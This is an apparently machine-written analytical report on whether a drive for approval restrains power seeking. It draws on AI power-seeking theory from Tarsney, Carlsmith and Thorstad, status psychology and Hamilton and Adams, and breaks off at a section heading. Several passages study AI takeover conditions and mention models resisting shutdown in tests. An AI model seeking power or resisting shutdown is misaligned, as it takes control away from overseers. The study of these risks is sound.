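# Does a drive for approval restrain power seeking or turn it into competition for status?

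## What a drive for approval is, and why power attracts agents with goals

People want others to like, admire and approve of them. An *approval drive* is the desire for that good opinion for its own sake, and not only for the jobs, favours or protection it brings. The *approver* is the person or group whose good opinion is wanted. Parents, friends, colleagues and voters can all be approvers, and most people have several at once.

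The drive for approval makes people keep their word, share what they have and work carefully. It also makes them boast, resent rivals and occasionally cheat to gain status. Philosophers were already arguing about its connection with power in the eighteenth century. The question now has practical importance because companies train AI systems partly on human approval, and some researchers ask whether future systems should be designed to have something like the human drive. The answer depends on how the drive affects an agent (a person, an organisation or a machine that acts on goals) when that agent could take more control.

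### A surgeon, a gang leader and an official

Three people in one town influence others in different ways. A surgeon's colleagues admire her, ask for her advice and follow it voluntarily. A gang leader gets his way because people are afraid to refuse him. Nobody likes or respects the official who issues building permits, but builders do as the official asks because they need the permits.

*Status* is a person's standing in the eyes of a group, shown by the respect and deference they receive. The surgeon has *prestige*, which is status that others give freely because they value someone's skill, knowledge or generosity. The gang leader has *dominance*, which is rank based on force, threats or intimidation. The official has *power*, which is control over resources, people or future options, whether or not anyone approves of the holder.

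Real people mix these. The gang leader also controls money and territory, and his own crew may admire him. But people have one without the other often enough that the two need separate words. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, give the example of a supervisor who got the job through nepotism and whose staff don't respect him. Their review of the psychological research uses "status" for what this report calls prestige, and treats it as one side of an exchange in which people defer to someone who seems good at what the group needs and willing to use that ability for others. Because this deference depends on how someone seems, a confident but incompetent person can get the same respect as an expert. An agent that wants admiration can therefore become useful or merely look useful.

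Anderson and colleagues also distinguish admiration from liking. A popular person can still rank low. The psychologist Steven Reiss went further and listed the desires for approval, social standing and influence as three separate basic motives, according to *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives*. Here, an approval drive covers both the wish to be liked and the wish to be admired. The difference still matters because a group can like all its members but cannot admire each of them more than the rest.

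The French philosopher Helvétius held that nobody wants esteem for itself. In *De l'homme*, published in 1773, after his death, he argued that people want happiness, that power is the means to happiness, and that esteem, honour and even virtue are "nothing other than love for power disguised under different names" (quoted in *Helvétius's challenge*). If he was right, seeking approval is just a way of seeking power, and there is no separate drive for approval that could restrain it.

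A motive's origin can differ from its object. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* proposes that approval and disapproval came to work as reward and punishment because they teach with little risk to the learner. A scolded child learns to leave the poisonous mushroom alone without having to eat it. On that account, people who cared about approval did better, but it doesn't follow that they cared about it *in order to* do better, any more than a hungry person eats in order to have descendants. A rough practical test is to offer someone more power in exchange for everyone's good opinion and nothing else. A person who wanted esteem only as a means to power would have no reason to hesitate.

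### Why almost any goal makes power useful

Many agents pursue power without wanting it for its own sake. *Instrumental power seeking* is the pursuit of power because it helps with almost any other long-term goal. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made the idea prominent in discussions of AI, in 2008 and 2012 respectively.

1. An agent has a goal that lies some way off, such as curing a disease or winning an election, and it can compare plans for getting there.
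2. It can do little for the goal if someone dismisses it, kills it or switches it off, so the better plans keep it in operation.
3. Money, energy, computing power and information raise the chance of success under most plans, so the better plans acquire them.
4. The agent cannot foresee everything, so it does well to keep its options open.
5. The plans that serve the goal best therefore tend to gain and hold power, even if the agent places no value on power as such.

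*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) turns this into a theorem. In its model, each position an agent could reach offers a set of lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. L(A) is the set of lotteries available from position A. Position A gives more power than position B if L(A) contains every lottery in L(B) and at least one more. Tarsney assumes we don't know what the agent wants, only that it maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent to everything. He also assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite and that any pattern of preferences is possible. Such an agent is more likely to choose A than B. The best lottery in L(B) is also in L(A), so A is never worse, and for some goals L(A) contains a better one. If A widens the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1.

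Survival fits the model. A dead agent has only one lottery available, the one in which it does nothing, and a living agent can also get that lottery by doing nothing. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned.

Most real choices are trade-offs, though, which the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A "veto" position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the others equally likely. A "boost" position lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome is certain to do so with the veto, but has a 5/6 chance with the boost. An agent that only wants one outcome gets it with probability 1/3 with the veto and 1/2 with the boost. The first agent would choose the veto and the second the boost, so no ranking of the two positions by power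 predicts both choices. Tarsney concludes that the argument predicts most about agents with a good chance at near-absolute power, which serves nearly every goal better than nearly any alternative. It predicts much less in a crowded world where rivals make seeking power risky and resource-intensive.

### When it becomes dangerous

The usefulness of power to an AI is far from enough to make the AI dangerous. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives three groups of conditions for an AI to seek power in ways its makers did not intend.

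To meet the conditions on agency, the AI must make plans, choose among them and act on the plan it chooses, and some of the plans it considers must involve taking power. The conditions on motivation require it to care, at least a little, about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to get power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to profit from stolen computers, even if they would be useful.

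The conditions on incentives get most of Carlsmith's attention. Taking power has to beat the best alternative by the agent's own lights. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She puts her chances at about even. Success brings $10 million and a life on the run. Four things enter her decision besides the odds: how content she is with her job (satisfaction), how much she wants the money on those terms (ambition), how much she minds lying and stealing (inhibition), and how much she fears getting caught (failure aversion). Put as rough arithmetic, with *p* for the chance of success, she steals if

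*p* × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − *p*) × failure aversion > satisfaction.

A drive for approval could change any term in this sum, so we can't tell which way the sum moves just from knowing that an agent wants approval. If she enjoys her colleagues' respect, her satisfaction rises. The thought of what they would say raises her inhibition, and the prospect of public disgrace raises her failure aversion. But if the people she most wants to impress admire wealth and nerve, her ambition also rises.

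The calculation also changes with the agent's strength. Carlsmith notes that an AI that could take over easily and by many routes would hardly need to think about failure, and could look for a route that its inhibitions allow. If the AI were restrained mostly by fear of disgrace, that restraint would then be at its weakest.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that the general argument supports such a strong conclusion. He separates three claims that its defenders tend to conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Even for ordinary people, the second claim does not follow from the first. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other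 people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. And very few people who do seek money or office want to rule the world.

Some of Thorstad's support for optimism about AI is weaker. He asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A chatbot's answer about a plan is poor evidence of what an agent would do while carrying one out, and Thorstad (2026) grants in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that some current models resist shutdown in tests. His logical point still holds. To predict whether an agent will grab power, one has to know what else it values and how much. Tarsney's theorem doesn't contradict this, since it concerns agents whose values nobody knows. A drive for approval could be one of those other values, and is perhaps the most familiar.

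### Restraint, redirection, or neither in general

If a drive for approval restrains power seeking, agents with a stronger drive take less control when they could take more. If two officials have the same discretion over permits, for example, the one who cares more about the town's good opinion should demand less from builders. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues along these lines in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*. He argues that a proposed part of the brain's reward system, which he calls Approval Reward, keeps most people from being ruthless.

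If the drive for approval *redirects* those agents, they strive just as hard, but for rank. The official who wants admiration may stop pressuring builders and start undermining the colleague whom everyone praises. This is *status competition*, rivalry over relative standing that includes efforts to push others down. These agents may even seek power again, because control over money and appointments helps them win admirers.

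The two predictions are easy to confuse in practice because both fit a finding that approval-seekers take less money. Telling them apart also requires looking at how the same people treated their rivals.

It is also possible that neither holds in general and that the result depends on circumstances. Five conditions look likely to matter most.

A drive for approval favours whatever the approver admires, even if that is conquest. Anderson and colleagues point out that a sports team gives status for athletic ability and a team of engineers does not. Similarly, a gang leader who wants his crew's admiration has reason to act very differently from one who wants his grandmother's.

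Approval can restrain an agent's conduct only if the approvers can withdraw it. The surgeon's colleagues can stop asking for her advice, and people do withhold approval in practice. *Be careful what you wish for* (2024) reports that groups give less status to those they see as wanting it. The gang leader's neighbours cannot withdraw their approval, or at least cannot safely show contempt. An agent that gains enough control over its approvers can keep receiving signs of approval however it behaves.

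An agent can want a certain amount of respect, which is an **absolute goal**, or more respect than others have, which is a **relative goal**. When the goal is relative, the agent's gain is others' loss. In *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth (2016) asked people whether they would prefer a status of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 while others averaged 6, or 4.5 while others averaged 4. Across 715 online participants and several versions of the choice, people tended to prefer outranking others, even when that meant a somewhat lower absolute status.

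Anderson and Hildreth also ran a laboratory experiment in which they gave 226 students false reports of how their groups had rated them. Students with a high rating felt better when the others had low ratings than when everyone's was high, though the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .051). When everyone had the same rating, whether it was high or low made no difference to their mood. Anderson and Hildreth interpret this as a wholly competitive desire for status. That may be too strong, because the students believed that the ratings would decide who led the group's next exercise, and equal ratings gave them the same chance of leading at either level. The results may have come partly from a wish to lead the exercise rather than a wish to rank above others.

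An agent that wants approval for what it is doing now has little reason to pursue a long-term plan. One that wants as much approval as possible over the next twenty years meets Carlsmith's condition on time horizon, and it has reason to secure its position and perhaps its audience. The distinction is less clear in people. A teenager may study chemistry to prepare for a medical career 15 years away, but Byrnes thinks such a student keeps going mostly because the plan brings approval, real or imagined, today.

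A drive for approval can respond to real onlookers or imagined ones. A person who cared only about reputation would want only to *appear* to follow the rules, as Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) put it, drawing on Adam Smith. Such a person has a reason to behave well only in front of witnesses. Someone who also feels the judgement of an imagined onlooker has a reason to behave well alone, since that onlooker sees everything. But an agent that imagines its own audience can imagine one that approves of whatever it does.

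## How people gain rank in villages and laboratory groups

A drive for approval favours whatever the approvers admire, so its effects depend on what real groups reward. Researchers have investigated this by studying how people gain *rank*, a person's place in a group's order of influence, whether it comes from respect or fear.

### Deference as payment for lessons

Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White supplied the theory behind most of this research in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). In their account, a beginner does better to copy the best archer in the village than the nearest one, but learning archery takes months at the archer's side, and the archer has no obvious reason to put up with that. In return, the beginner runs errands, offers praise and gives way in discussions. Henrich and Gil-White argue that natural selection favoured learners who were disposed to ingratiate themselves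 like this, because they got better lessons.

Deference is visible, so a newcomer who can't tell a good arrow from a bad one can still see whom everyone crowds around and learn from that person first. This saves time, but it also spreads mistakes. Cheng (2020), in *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy*, notes that followers adopt a prestigious person's views even on subjects outside that person's expertise.

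Generosity is useful under this arrangement because followers can go elsewhere. An archer who hides his methods or sneers at beginners will lose them to a friendlier archer. He also gives up fairly little by teaching, since a trick still works for him after he has explained it. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, treat followers' freedom to leave as the real difference between prestige and dominance. Dominant people give things away too, but they can use a regular gift as a threat if they are able to stop it.

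The theory explains why people grant deference, but not why anyone would want it for its own sake.

### Rank through fear

Dominance is much older than prestige. Humans share it with chimpanzees, chickens and many other animals that live in groups, and biologists explain it with a game called Hawk–Dove. Two animals meet over a carcass. A Hawk fights for it, and a Dove shares it with another Dove but backs off from a Hawk. Suppose that the carcass is worth 4 and that losing a fight costs 10. Two Doves get 2 each. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets 4 and the Dove gets 0. Two evenly matched Hawks each get, on average,

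½ × 4 − ½ × 10 = −3.

An animal that is sure its opponent will play Hawk should therefore back off, since 0 is better than −3, and one that is sure its opponent will play Dove should fight. Both can avoid a harmful fight if they know in advance which of them will yield. Almost any sign can decide this, including size, the result of an earlier fight or who arrived first. Once each pair has settled which animal yields, the group has a pecking order and fewer serious fights.

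Human infants also seem to use cues such as body size to predict who will give way to whom, according to experiments with six- to ten-month-olds cited by Zeng and colleagues. But a dominant animal's position depends on its ability to do more harm than the others can. Subordinates can leave, attack together, or withhold anything useful they provide, such as grooming or help with hunting.

### How foraging bands keep a would-be chief down

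Bands of nomadic hunters and gatherers often have no chief with the power to give orders. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* that keeping it that way takes constant effort. On his account, people would like to dominate others but dread having a master even more, so the weaker members of a band join forces against anyone who tries to rule them. He called this a *reverse dominance hierarchy*. According to a review in American Scientist, he chose the phrase so that readers wouldn't think egalitarian societies lack competition or order. *The Inverted Pyramid* (2011), an essay on the book, quotes Boehm's claim that this political style is "highly predictable" wherever people live in small, self-governing groups.

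Zeng and colleagues describe sanctions that escalate from criticism and ridicule to ostracism and finally execution. Giving orders or keeping too much food can be enough to provoke them. People can use language to plot together, and a weak man can kill a strong one from a distance with a poisoned arrow. People who don't want a confrontation can often move to another band where they have relatives by marriage or partners in gift exchange.

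Richard Lee, an anthropologist who lived with !Kung foragers in the Kalahari in the 1960s, experienced the ridicule himself. He bought a large ox for a Christmas feast, and for days people told him that it was a bag of bones and that everyone would go hungry. When they slaughtered the ox, it was covered in fat, and they enjoyed eating it. One of the men later explained that they treat their own hunters the same way, because a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief and of the others as his servants. They call his meat worthless to cool his pride.

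Nobody in Lee's story wanted the hunters to bring back less meat. Cheng makes a similar distinction between leveling dominance and leveling prestige. People level dominance by attacking the dominant person's ability to coerce them, but they usually level prestige by going after wealth or undeserved credit and leaving the skill alone. In many foraging societies, a successful hunter has no right to distribute the meat, and his family gets no larger share. Cheng suggests that sharing meat this way is a kind of insurance, because hunting is unpredictable and the meat can't be stored.

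Zeng and colleagues reanalysed 46 studies of men's fertility in 33 non-industrial societies and found that better hunters still had more surviving children, with a correlation of roughly 0.3. The correlation for physically formidable men was roughly 0.2. A hunter who wants esteem in such a band therefore has good reason to bring home meat without boasting about it.

Levelling can also fail. Everyone benefits when a bully loses power, but the first person to stand up to him may get hurt. Cheng notes that dominant individuals exploit this by using their allies against dissenters, restricting information and setting people against one another. A bully who succeeds at this can ignore what most of the band thinks of him.

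### Respect and fear in four Colombian communities

Ethnographers' stories give little idea of how often levelling happens or how much its targets lose. Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues measured both in rural Colombia in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance* (manuscript, August 2025). They worked with 496 adults in four communities: a coastal village that depends on fishing and wage labour (186 people), a rainforest settlement of small farmers (154), a highland community that grows coffee and sugarcane (45) and a community near the capital where many people work on flower farms (111).

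Each participant looked at photographs of adults in the community and put green tokens on the people they considered especially worthy of respect and purple tokens on those they found contemptible. They did the same for people who were dominant or passive, trusted or distrusted, and liked or feared. They also marked the people they had spent time with in the past month.

Participants then played three games with the same photographs and real money:

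- **Giving.** They had 20,000 to 30,000 pesos in coins, which they could keep or place on anyone's photograph.
- **Taking.** A coin lay on each photograph, and they could take it or leave it for that person.
- **Punishing.** They had 15,000 pesos, which they could keep or spend on red tokens. Each token cost 1,000 pesos and took 4,000 from its target.

All the choices were private, and the targets never learned who had made them. The stakes averaged about $45 per person, or two days' pay at the minimum wage.

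Prestige went with better treatment in all four communities. People gave more to neighbours they respected, trusted them more and more often counted them as friends. They also took less from them and punished them less. The only exception on any measure was on the coast, where respect did not go with less fear.

Dominance had mixed effects. In three of the four communities, people were somewhat more likely to befriend, trust and give to neighbours they saw as dominant, though the effects were much smaller than for prestige. In the highland community, the smallest, these effects were all negative. People also feared, distrusted and punished dominant neighbours more, and everywhere except on the coast they took more from them. When Redhead and colleagues added up what each person received or lost through other people's choices, the total rose with prestige and fell with dominance.

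This supports Boehm's idea that people bring would-be dominators down to their own level, but the punishment was mild. One person paid to punish another in 619 of about 72,000 possible pairs. Nobody could afford more than 15 tokens, which kept the possible number low, but most people kept most of their money. Taking was far more common. Participants took the coin from about 57% of the photographs.

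The money people kept or took for themselves is more relevant to whether approval restrains anyone. Redhead and colleagues found no strong link between a person's reputation and this amount. The taking game let players profit at a neighbour's expense without the neighbour finding out, and the most respected villagers don't seem to have taken much less than anyone else. This is some evidence against the idea that prestigious people are generally more reluctant to take, but it isn't strong, because taking a coin worth a few cents may not have seemed selfish when most people were doing it.

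In all four communities, people gave more to neighbours who called them prestigious (correlations of 0.40 to 0.65). In three of the four, they also gave slightly more to neighbours who called them dominant (0.12 to 0.16). Redhead and colleagues suggest that dominant people use selective generosity to keep a circle of allies. But the gifts were anonymous, so they couldn't win anyone's support. They may simply reflect existing ties of help and friendship.

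The study covers a single period, so it is hard to tell whether villagers resent a man because he is domineering or call him domineering because they already resent him.

### Twenty minutes on the moon

Laboratory studies avoid part of this problem by starting with strangers. In *Two Ways to the Top* (2013), Cheng, Tracy and colleagues put 191 Canadian students into 36 same-sex groups of four to six. Each student first ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. The group then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, and each member would earn $5 if it was a good one.

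Afterwards the students rated one another on eight statements about dominance, such as "I am afraid of him/her", and eight about prestige, such as "I respect and admire him/her". They also rated one another's influence, as did two research assistants who watched the videos. For a measure that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, Cheng and colleagues compared each student's private ranking with the group's final one:

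influence = −(|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + … + |p₁₅ − g₁₅|)

Here p₁ is the place the student gave the first item and g₁ is the place the group gave it. A score of 0 means the group's list matched the student's exactly, and lower scores mean the two lists differed more.

The table gives the correlations with the group members' ratings of dominance and prestige. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

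| | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, according to the group | .68 | .57 |
| Influence, according to the observers | .57 | .38 |
| Influence on the final ranking | .17 | .17 |
| Liking, according to the group | −.06 | .73 |
| Liking, according to the observers | −.18 | .38 |

Dominance and prestige both led to influence. The two were almost unrelated (.01), which counts against the idea that dominant students gained influence only because they seemed competent. They didn't gain it by being likeable either, since their own groups were neutral about them and the observers mildly disliked them. Zeng and colleagues broke these groups down by sex and report that women liked dominant women less (−.24), while dominant men were not liked any less.

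The size of the effects depends heavily on how influence is measured. In a statistical model, dominance and prestige explained 84% of the differences in how influential the students seemed to their groups, but only 12% of the differences in how closely the final ranking followed their own, so students who looked like leaders had only a little more effect on the answer. There was also little fear in the groups. The average dominance rating was 2.34 on a scale from 1 to 7, and observers judged dominance by whether someone was "bossy and pushy". We can learn more from the experiment about overbearing classmates than about people whom others obey for fear of violence.

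For a second study, Cheng and colleagues showed clips from these videos to 59 other students wearing eye trackers. Each student watched six 20-second clips of the same three people. Over the two minutes, viewers looked at a person about 1.6 seconds longer for each extra point of dominance they saw in that person, and about 1.9 seconds longer for each extra point of prestige. These estimates are adjusted for how much each person spoke and where they sat. It isn't clear how much the result shows about rank, since a viewer may watch one person to learn something and another to anticipate a threat.

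### What happens over a semester

A group that lasts only 20 minutes has little time to turn against a bully. Redhead, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the dynamics of social hierarchy*, followed 263 students in 66 project groups over a 16-week course. The project counted for 30% of the grade, so the students had reason to want competent teammates. They rated one another's prestige, dominance and rank in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 16.

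In week 2, prestige and dominance both predicted rank, with correlations of .32 and .20 respectively. After that, a rise in prestige predicted a later rise in rank, with an estimated effect of 0.33 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.66). The estimate for dominance was 0.12 (−0.09 to 0.38). Prestige therefore helped over time, but it is unknown whether dominance did, because its interval includes both zero and the estimate for prestige. Cheng's later review overstates this result by describing it as a sharp decline in dominant students' influence. The dominant students kept their reputation for dominance.

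A newer study had similar findings. *Dominance benefits men and prestige benefits women in social influence* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on research by Hemant Kakkar, who analysed almost 230,000 tweets by 188 Twitter users. Men who described themselves as more dominant got more retweets, while women who did so got fewer. Prestige helped women more than men. Over time, dominance became somewhat less useful for both sexes, and prestige somewhat more useful. Retweets are a crude measure of influence, though, since people also share posts that annoy them.

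The largest effect in the semester study was in the opposite direction. A rise in rank predicted a later rise in prestige, meaning respect for a student's abilities, with an estimate of 1.10 (0.66 to 1.58). The same teammates rated both rank and prestige, so some of this effect may come from a general good impression that influenced both ratings. But if leading a group does make people admire the leader, anyone who wants admiration has a reason to seek the lead. An approval drive could therefore produce a desire for power even in a group that never rewards intimidation.

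Prestige can also concentrate influence among very few people, even when nobody threatens anyone. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* describes a computer model in which agents defer to those with more prestige, and one number sets how strongly they do so. When that number was 2 or higher, influence became very unequal, and sometimes a single agent held nearly all of it. The researchers then measured the same tendency in human volunteers and found it strong enough to produce steep inequality in the model.

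Prestige may not be as harmless a route to high rank as the research can make it seem. Cheng finds no sign that people form coalitions against prestigious individuals as they do against bullies. That makes sense if the prestigious person is useful to everyone, but it also means that someone who gains power through admiration may meet very little resistance.

### Does causing harm earn status at all?

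In *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020) doubt that dominance is a separate route to status. They point out that strong, assertive people can often greatly help others as well as harm them. A man who can break someone's arm can also defend the village or stop a thief. If his neighbours look up to him, they may be responding to the protection rather than the threat.

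To separate the two, Durkee and colleagues used a list of 240 traits, acts and events, such as "being physically strong" and "doing work for charity". In an earlier project, 2,751 people in 14 countries had rated how much each item would raise or lower someone's "status and reputation" in the eyes of their peers. Durkee and colleagues recruited 515 Americans and kept the answers of the 425 who passed their attention checks. Each participant rated the whole list on one of four questions: a person's ability to benefit others, willingness to benefit others, ability to harm others, or willingness to use aggression for selfish ends.

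The ability and willingness to benefit others, and the ability and willingness to do harm, were each associated with higher status when considered separately. The researchers then put all four into one model, which estimates the effect of each when the other three stay the same. The effects of ability and willingness to benefit others ranged from 0.28 to 0.60. The effect of the ability to do harm was 0.11 for men, and the estimate of 0.06 for women was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Willingness to do harm had no detectable effect for either sex. Durkee and colleagues conclude that people around the world grant status for providing benefits, and little or none for harm that helps nobody.

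Zeng and colleagues, two of whom worked on the moon experiment, object that the question about "status and reputation" brought prestige to mind, and that some translations even used a word for prestige. They also argue that the ratings of benefit and harm overlapped so much that a statistical model can't reliably separate them. When researchers reanalysed the data to deal with the overlap, dominance did matter, though less than prestige. In real groups, where people rate others they have met, dominance and prestige are usually unrelated or negatively related.

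In one study by the psychologist Patricia Hawley, pairs of children competed for an attractive toy. Some got it by helping or giving advice, and others by pushing, grabbing or insulting. In Hawley's wider research, children who combined aggression with helpfulness controlled the most resources. A survey of ethnographic records found that coercive authority contributed to leadership in 59% of the traditional societies it covered.

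The two sides disagree largely because they define success differently. Durkee and colleagues asked how people's opinion of someone changes. Zeng and colleagues are more interested in who gets his way, even against other people's wishes. Both sides are right about a bully who gets a toy without anyone thinking better of him.

If Durkee and colleagues are correct, a person who wants others' good opinion for its own sake gains almost nothing from hurting people and should prefer to be useful. A person who only wants control may find that threats work well enough. But Durkee and colleagues allow that aggression may work better when a coalition uses it against outsiders and its own members share the gains. Someone who harms outsiders in this way could earn sincere admiration from the members who benefit.

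### Reputation is a poor measure of motive

None of these studies measured how much their participants wanted approval. The Colombian villagers and the students rated their neighbours and teammates, and the raters in 14 countries judged items on a list. Kakkar's Twitter users described themselves, but only their behaviour towards others. A potter who thinks only about pots may have the most prestige in the village, while a man desperate for admiration may have none because everyone can tell. The studies provide a lot of evidence about which behaviour groups reward, and they suggest what someone who wants approval would learn from living in a group, but they can't show that people with a stronger drive for approval behave better.

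Cheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments by the psychologist Vladas Griskevicius and others that come closer to measuring motive. About 48% of men and 45% of women gave concern for status or reputation as the main reason for their last act of aggression. Prompting people to think about status made both sexes more inclined to be aggressive. This fits the idea that the drive for approval redirects people into rivalry. However, a wish for status is narrower than a wish for approval, and prompting people to think about rank may leave out the part of the drive that makes them kind.

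*Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of work on status and identity, finds that almost no brain-imaging study distinguishes freely given respect from rank in general. A participant who watches his name climb a ranking on a screen may be enjoying admiration, victory or the prospect of a prize.

A better test would measure how much people want others to think well of them, then give them real control over something that others need. It would also have to vary whether anyone is watching.

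## What people with authority do when they want to be admired

In 1788, while Americans debated the proposed Constitution, Alexander Hamilton defended its rule that a president could run for re-election any number of times. Critics wanted to make presidents leave after a fixed period, but Hamilton argued in *Federalist 72* (reproduced by Teaching American History) that this would take away a president's best reasons for behaving well.

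Hamilton called love of fame "the ruling passion of the noblest minds". He argued that it would lead a president to take on long and difficult projects for the public benefit, but only if he expected to finish them. A president who knew he would have to leave halfway might never begin, because his reputation would depend on a successor who might be incompetent or hostile.

Hamilton also considered worse men. A greedy president who could not serve another term would steal as much as he could before he left. If he could win another term, he might make do with the normal rewards of the job rather than risk losing them. If he was vain as well as greedy, he would also risk losing his honours. Hamilton worried most about an ambitious president who knew that no amount of merit could keep him in office, because he could then stay only by seizing power.

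Only part of this argument is about a drive for approval. The president who loves fame wants the voters' good opinion for its own sake. The greedy president wants it because it keeps him close to the money, and he would stop caring about it if he could stay in office without their votes.

John Adams was less confident about that love of fame. As vice president, he published the *Discourses on Davila* (1790–91), a series of newspaper essays. About a dozen of them deal with the "passion for distinction", his term for the desire to be noticed and honoured. AdamSmithWorks' *John Adams, Adam Smith, and the Passion for Distinction* (2025) traces much of their psychology to Adam Smith, whom Adams quoted for more than five pages without naming him.

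Adams thought that a single passion drove several kinds of behaviour. He called it *emulation* when someone tries to outdo others through honest work, and *ambition* when someone seeks power to gain distinction. He called it *jealousy* when a person fears that someone below him will rise above him, and *envy* when he wants to pull down someone who stands higher. In a later letter to one of his sons (Massachusetts Historical Society, *Adams Family Correspondence*, volume 10), he called emulation the source of many virtues and of "many Vices and much Evil".

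Helvétius claimed that the desire for esteem is a disguised love of power. Adams's definition of ambition reverses this, making power the means and esteem the end. If Adams was right, a person could fight hard for office without caring about power for its own sake.

The two men also disagreed about elections. Hamilton wanted to keep the prize within a president's reach so that he would keep earning it. Adams thought contests for the prize led to faction and corruption, and in his last essay he concluded that hereditary succession had caused fewer evils than frequent elections. His opponents called him a monarchist, and the later book edition omitted that essay.

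### Leaders with a talented subordinate

Jealousy in Adams's sense is fairly easy to provoke in a laboratory. The psychologists Maner and Mead (2010) did so in five experiments, reported in *The essential tension between leadership and power*. They measured how much each participant wanted two kinds of rank, using statements that Maner and Case (2016) later listed in *Dominance and Prestige*. People high in *dominance motivation* agreed with statements such as "I like to give orders and get things going", while those high in *prestige motivation* agreed with ones such as "I like to be admired for my achievements".

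These scores measure what people want, whatever their actual rank.

The basic design had three conditions:

- **Secure leader.** The participant directed the group's task, evaluated the other members and decided how to divide the pay. Nobody could take over the role.
- **Insecure leader.** The participant had the same authority, but the researchers said that roles might change depending on how everyone performed.
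- **No leader.** Everyone had equal authority and equal pay.

The experimenter then mentioned in passing that one group member was especially good at the task. This person could help the group the most and was also the most likely to replace an insecure leader.

Maner and Charleen Case published four more experiments in 2014. In one, undergraduates expected to lead a group in a verbal task, and a better score would win the group more prizes, according to Kellogg Insight's *Why Bad Bosses Sabotage Their Teams* (2015). The table shows some of the choices from both sets of experiments. Its middle column applies only to insecure leaders.

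| Decision | High dominance motivation | High prestige motivation |
|---|---|---|
| The skilled member's job in a puzzle task | Timing the others with a stopwatch | A job with real influence |
| Whom to send home when there are too many people | The skilled member | Not the skilled member |
| How many useful clues to share with the group | Kept back most of the best ones | Shared them freely |
| How much the skilled member can message the others | Very little | Encouraged contact |
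| A work partner for the skilled member | Someone with a clashing personality | Did not try to prevent a friendship |

Many of these choices were bad for the group. Case and Maner told some leaders that the group would do better if everyone worked in the same room, but those with high dominance motivation still put the skilled member in a room alone. In another of the lab's experiments, leaders arranged two chairs at a workstation. Those with high dominance motivation and an insecure position left about 5 inches between themselves and the skilled subordinate, compared with about 25 inches when nobody was in charge. They sat closer the more they worried about being outdone.

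Dominance-minded people behaved well when their position was secure or their group had no leader. Maner and Mead also found that the sabotage disappeared when the group was competing with another group, and that dominance-minded leaders then saw the skilled member as less of a threat. Most leaders in the experiments acted in the group's interest.

Adams was right that people in authority can become jealous of those below them. But in these experiments, jealousy was associated with a wish to give orders, not with a wish for admiration, even though leaders who wanted admiration had a reason to hold back a talented subordinate who could take their admirers as well as their job. This counts against the idea that a drive for approval simply redirects people into attacking rivals.

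Prestige-minded leaders didn't damage their group to protect their rank, but another pair of experiments suggests that they do protect it when doing so doesn't hurt the group. In one, Maner and other colleagues let participants bet some or all of the $5 they had earned on their performance in a mental task. Those who did well got back three times their bet, and those who did badly lost it. Leaders who scored low on both motives bet more than people in groups without a leader, while leaders who scored high on either motive bet less. The other experiment used a different test of risk-taking and varied how secure the leaders were. This time, the caution appeared only in leaders who could lose their position.

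People who were still trying to reach the top behaved similarly. Maner and Case describe experiments in which the group had no leader yet but someone could become one. Dominance-minded participants disrupted communication and spread negative gossip about other members. Prestige-minded participants, if anything, tried to help the group run smoothly.

### Why it is hard to pick out the good motive

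People who want admiration usually want authority too. Across the lab's studies, the correlation between the two motives ranged from about 0.30 to 0.65. The statistics alone therefore don't show that organisations should promote people who want admiration.

Maner and his colleagues dealt with this overlap by putting both scores into one statistical model:

sabotage = *a* × dominance motivation + *b* × prestige motivation

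Here *b* describes the difference between two leaders who want authority equally but differ by one unit in how much they want admiration. In real life, the leader who wants more admiration will probably want more authority as well. If both scores are on the same standard scale and *r* is the correlation between them, the average difference in sabotage for each extra unit of prestige motivation is

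*b* + *r* × *a*.

Suppose that *a* is 0.4, *b* is −0.2 and *r* is 0.5. The sum is −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0. A company that chose leaders only for how much they wanted admiration would get as much sabotage as before, even though the wish for admiration reduces sabotage when dominance motivation stays the same. I made these values up, but the correlation is within the range the researchers found.

The questionnaire relies on people to report that they want status, which they may prefer to hide because groups give less status to those they see as wanting it. One of the prestige statements, "I want to be an important person in my community", would also suit someone who wants to control that community. And because the researchers measured these motives rather than creating them, something else about prestige-minded people, such as kindness, may explain their good behaviour.

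The stakes were also low, since a student who leads strangers through a puzzle for one session has no salary, career or public name to lose. Some students sabotaged their groups even with so little to gain, but we can't infer from this whether prestige-minded people would hold back from sabotage if they had to give up a real office to a talented deputy.

### The popular choice and the better one

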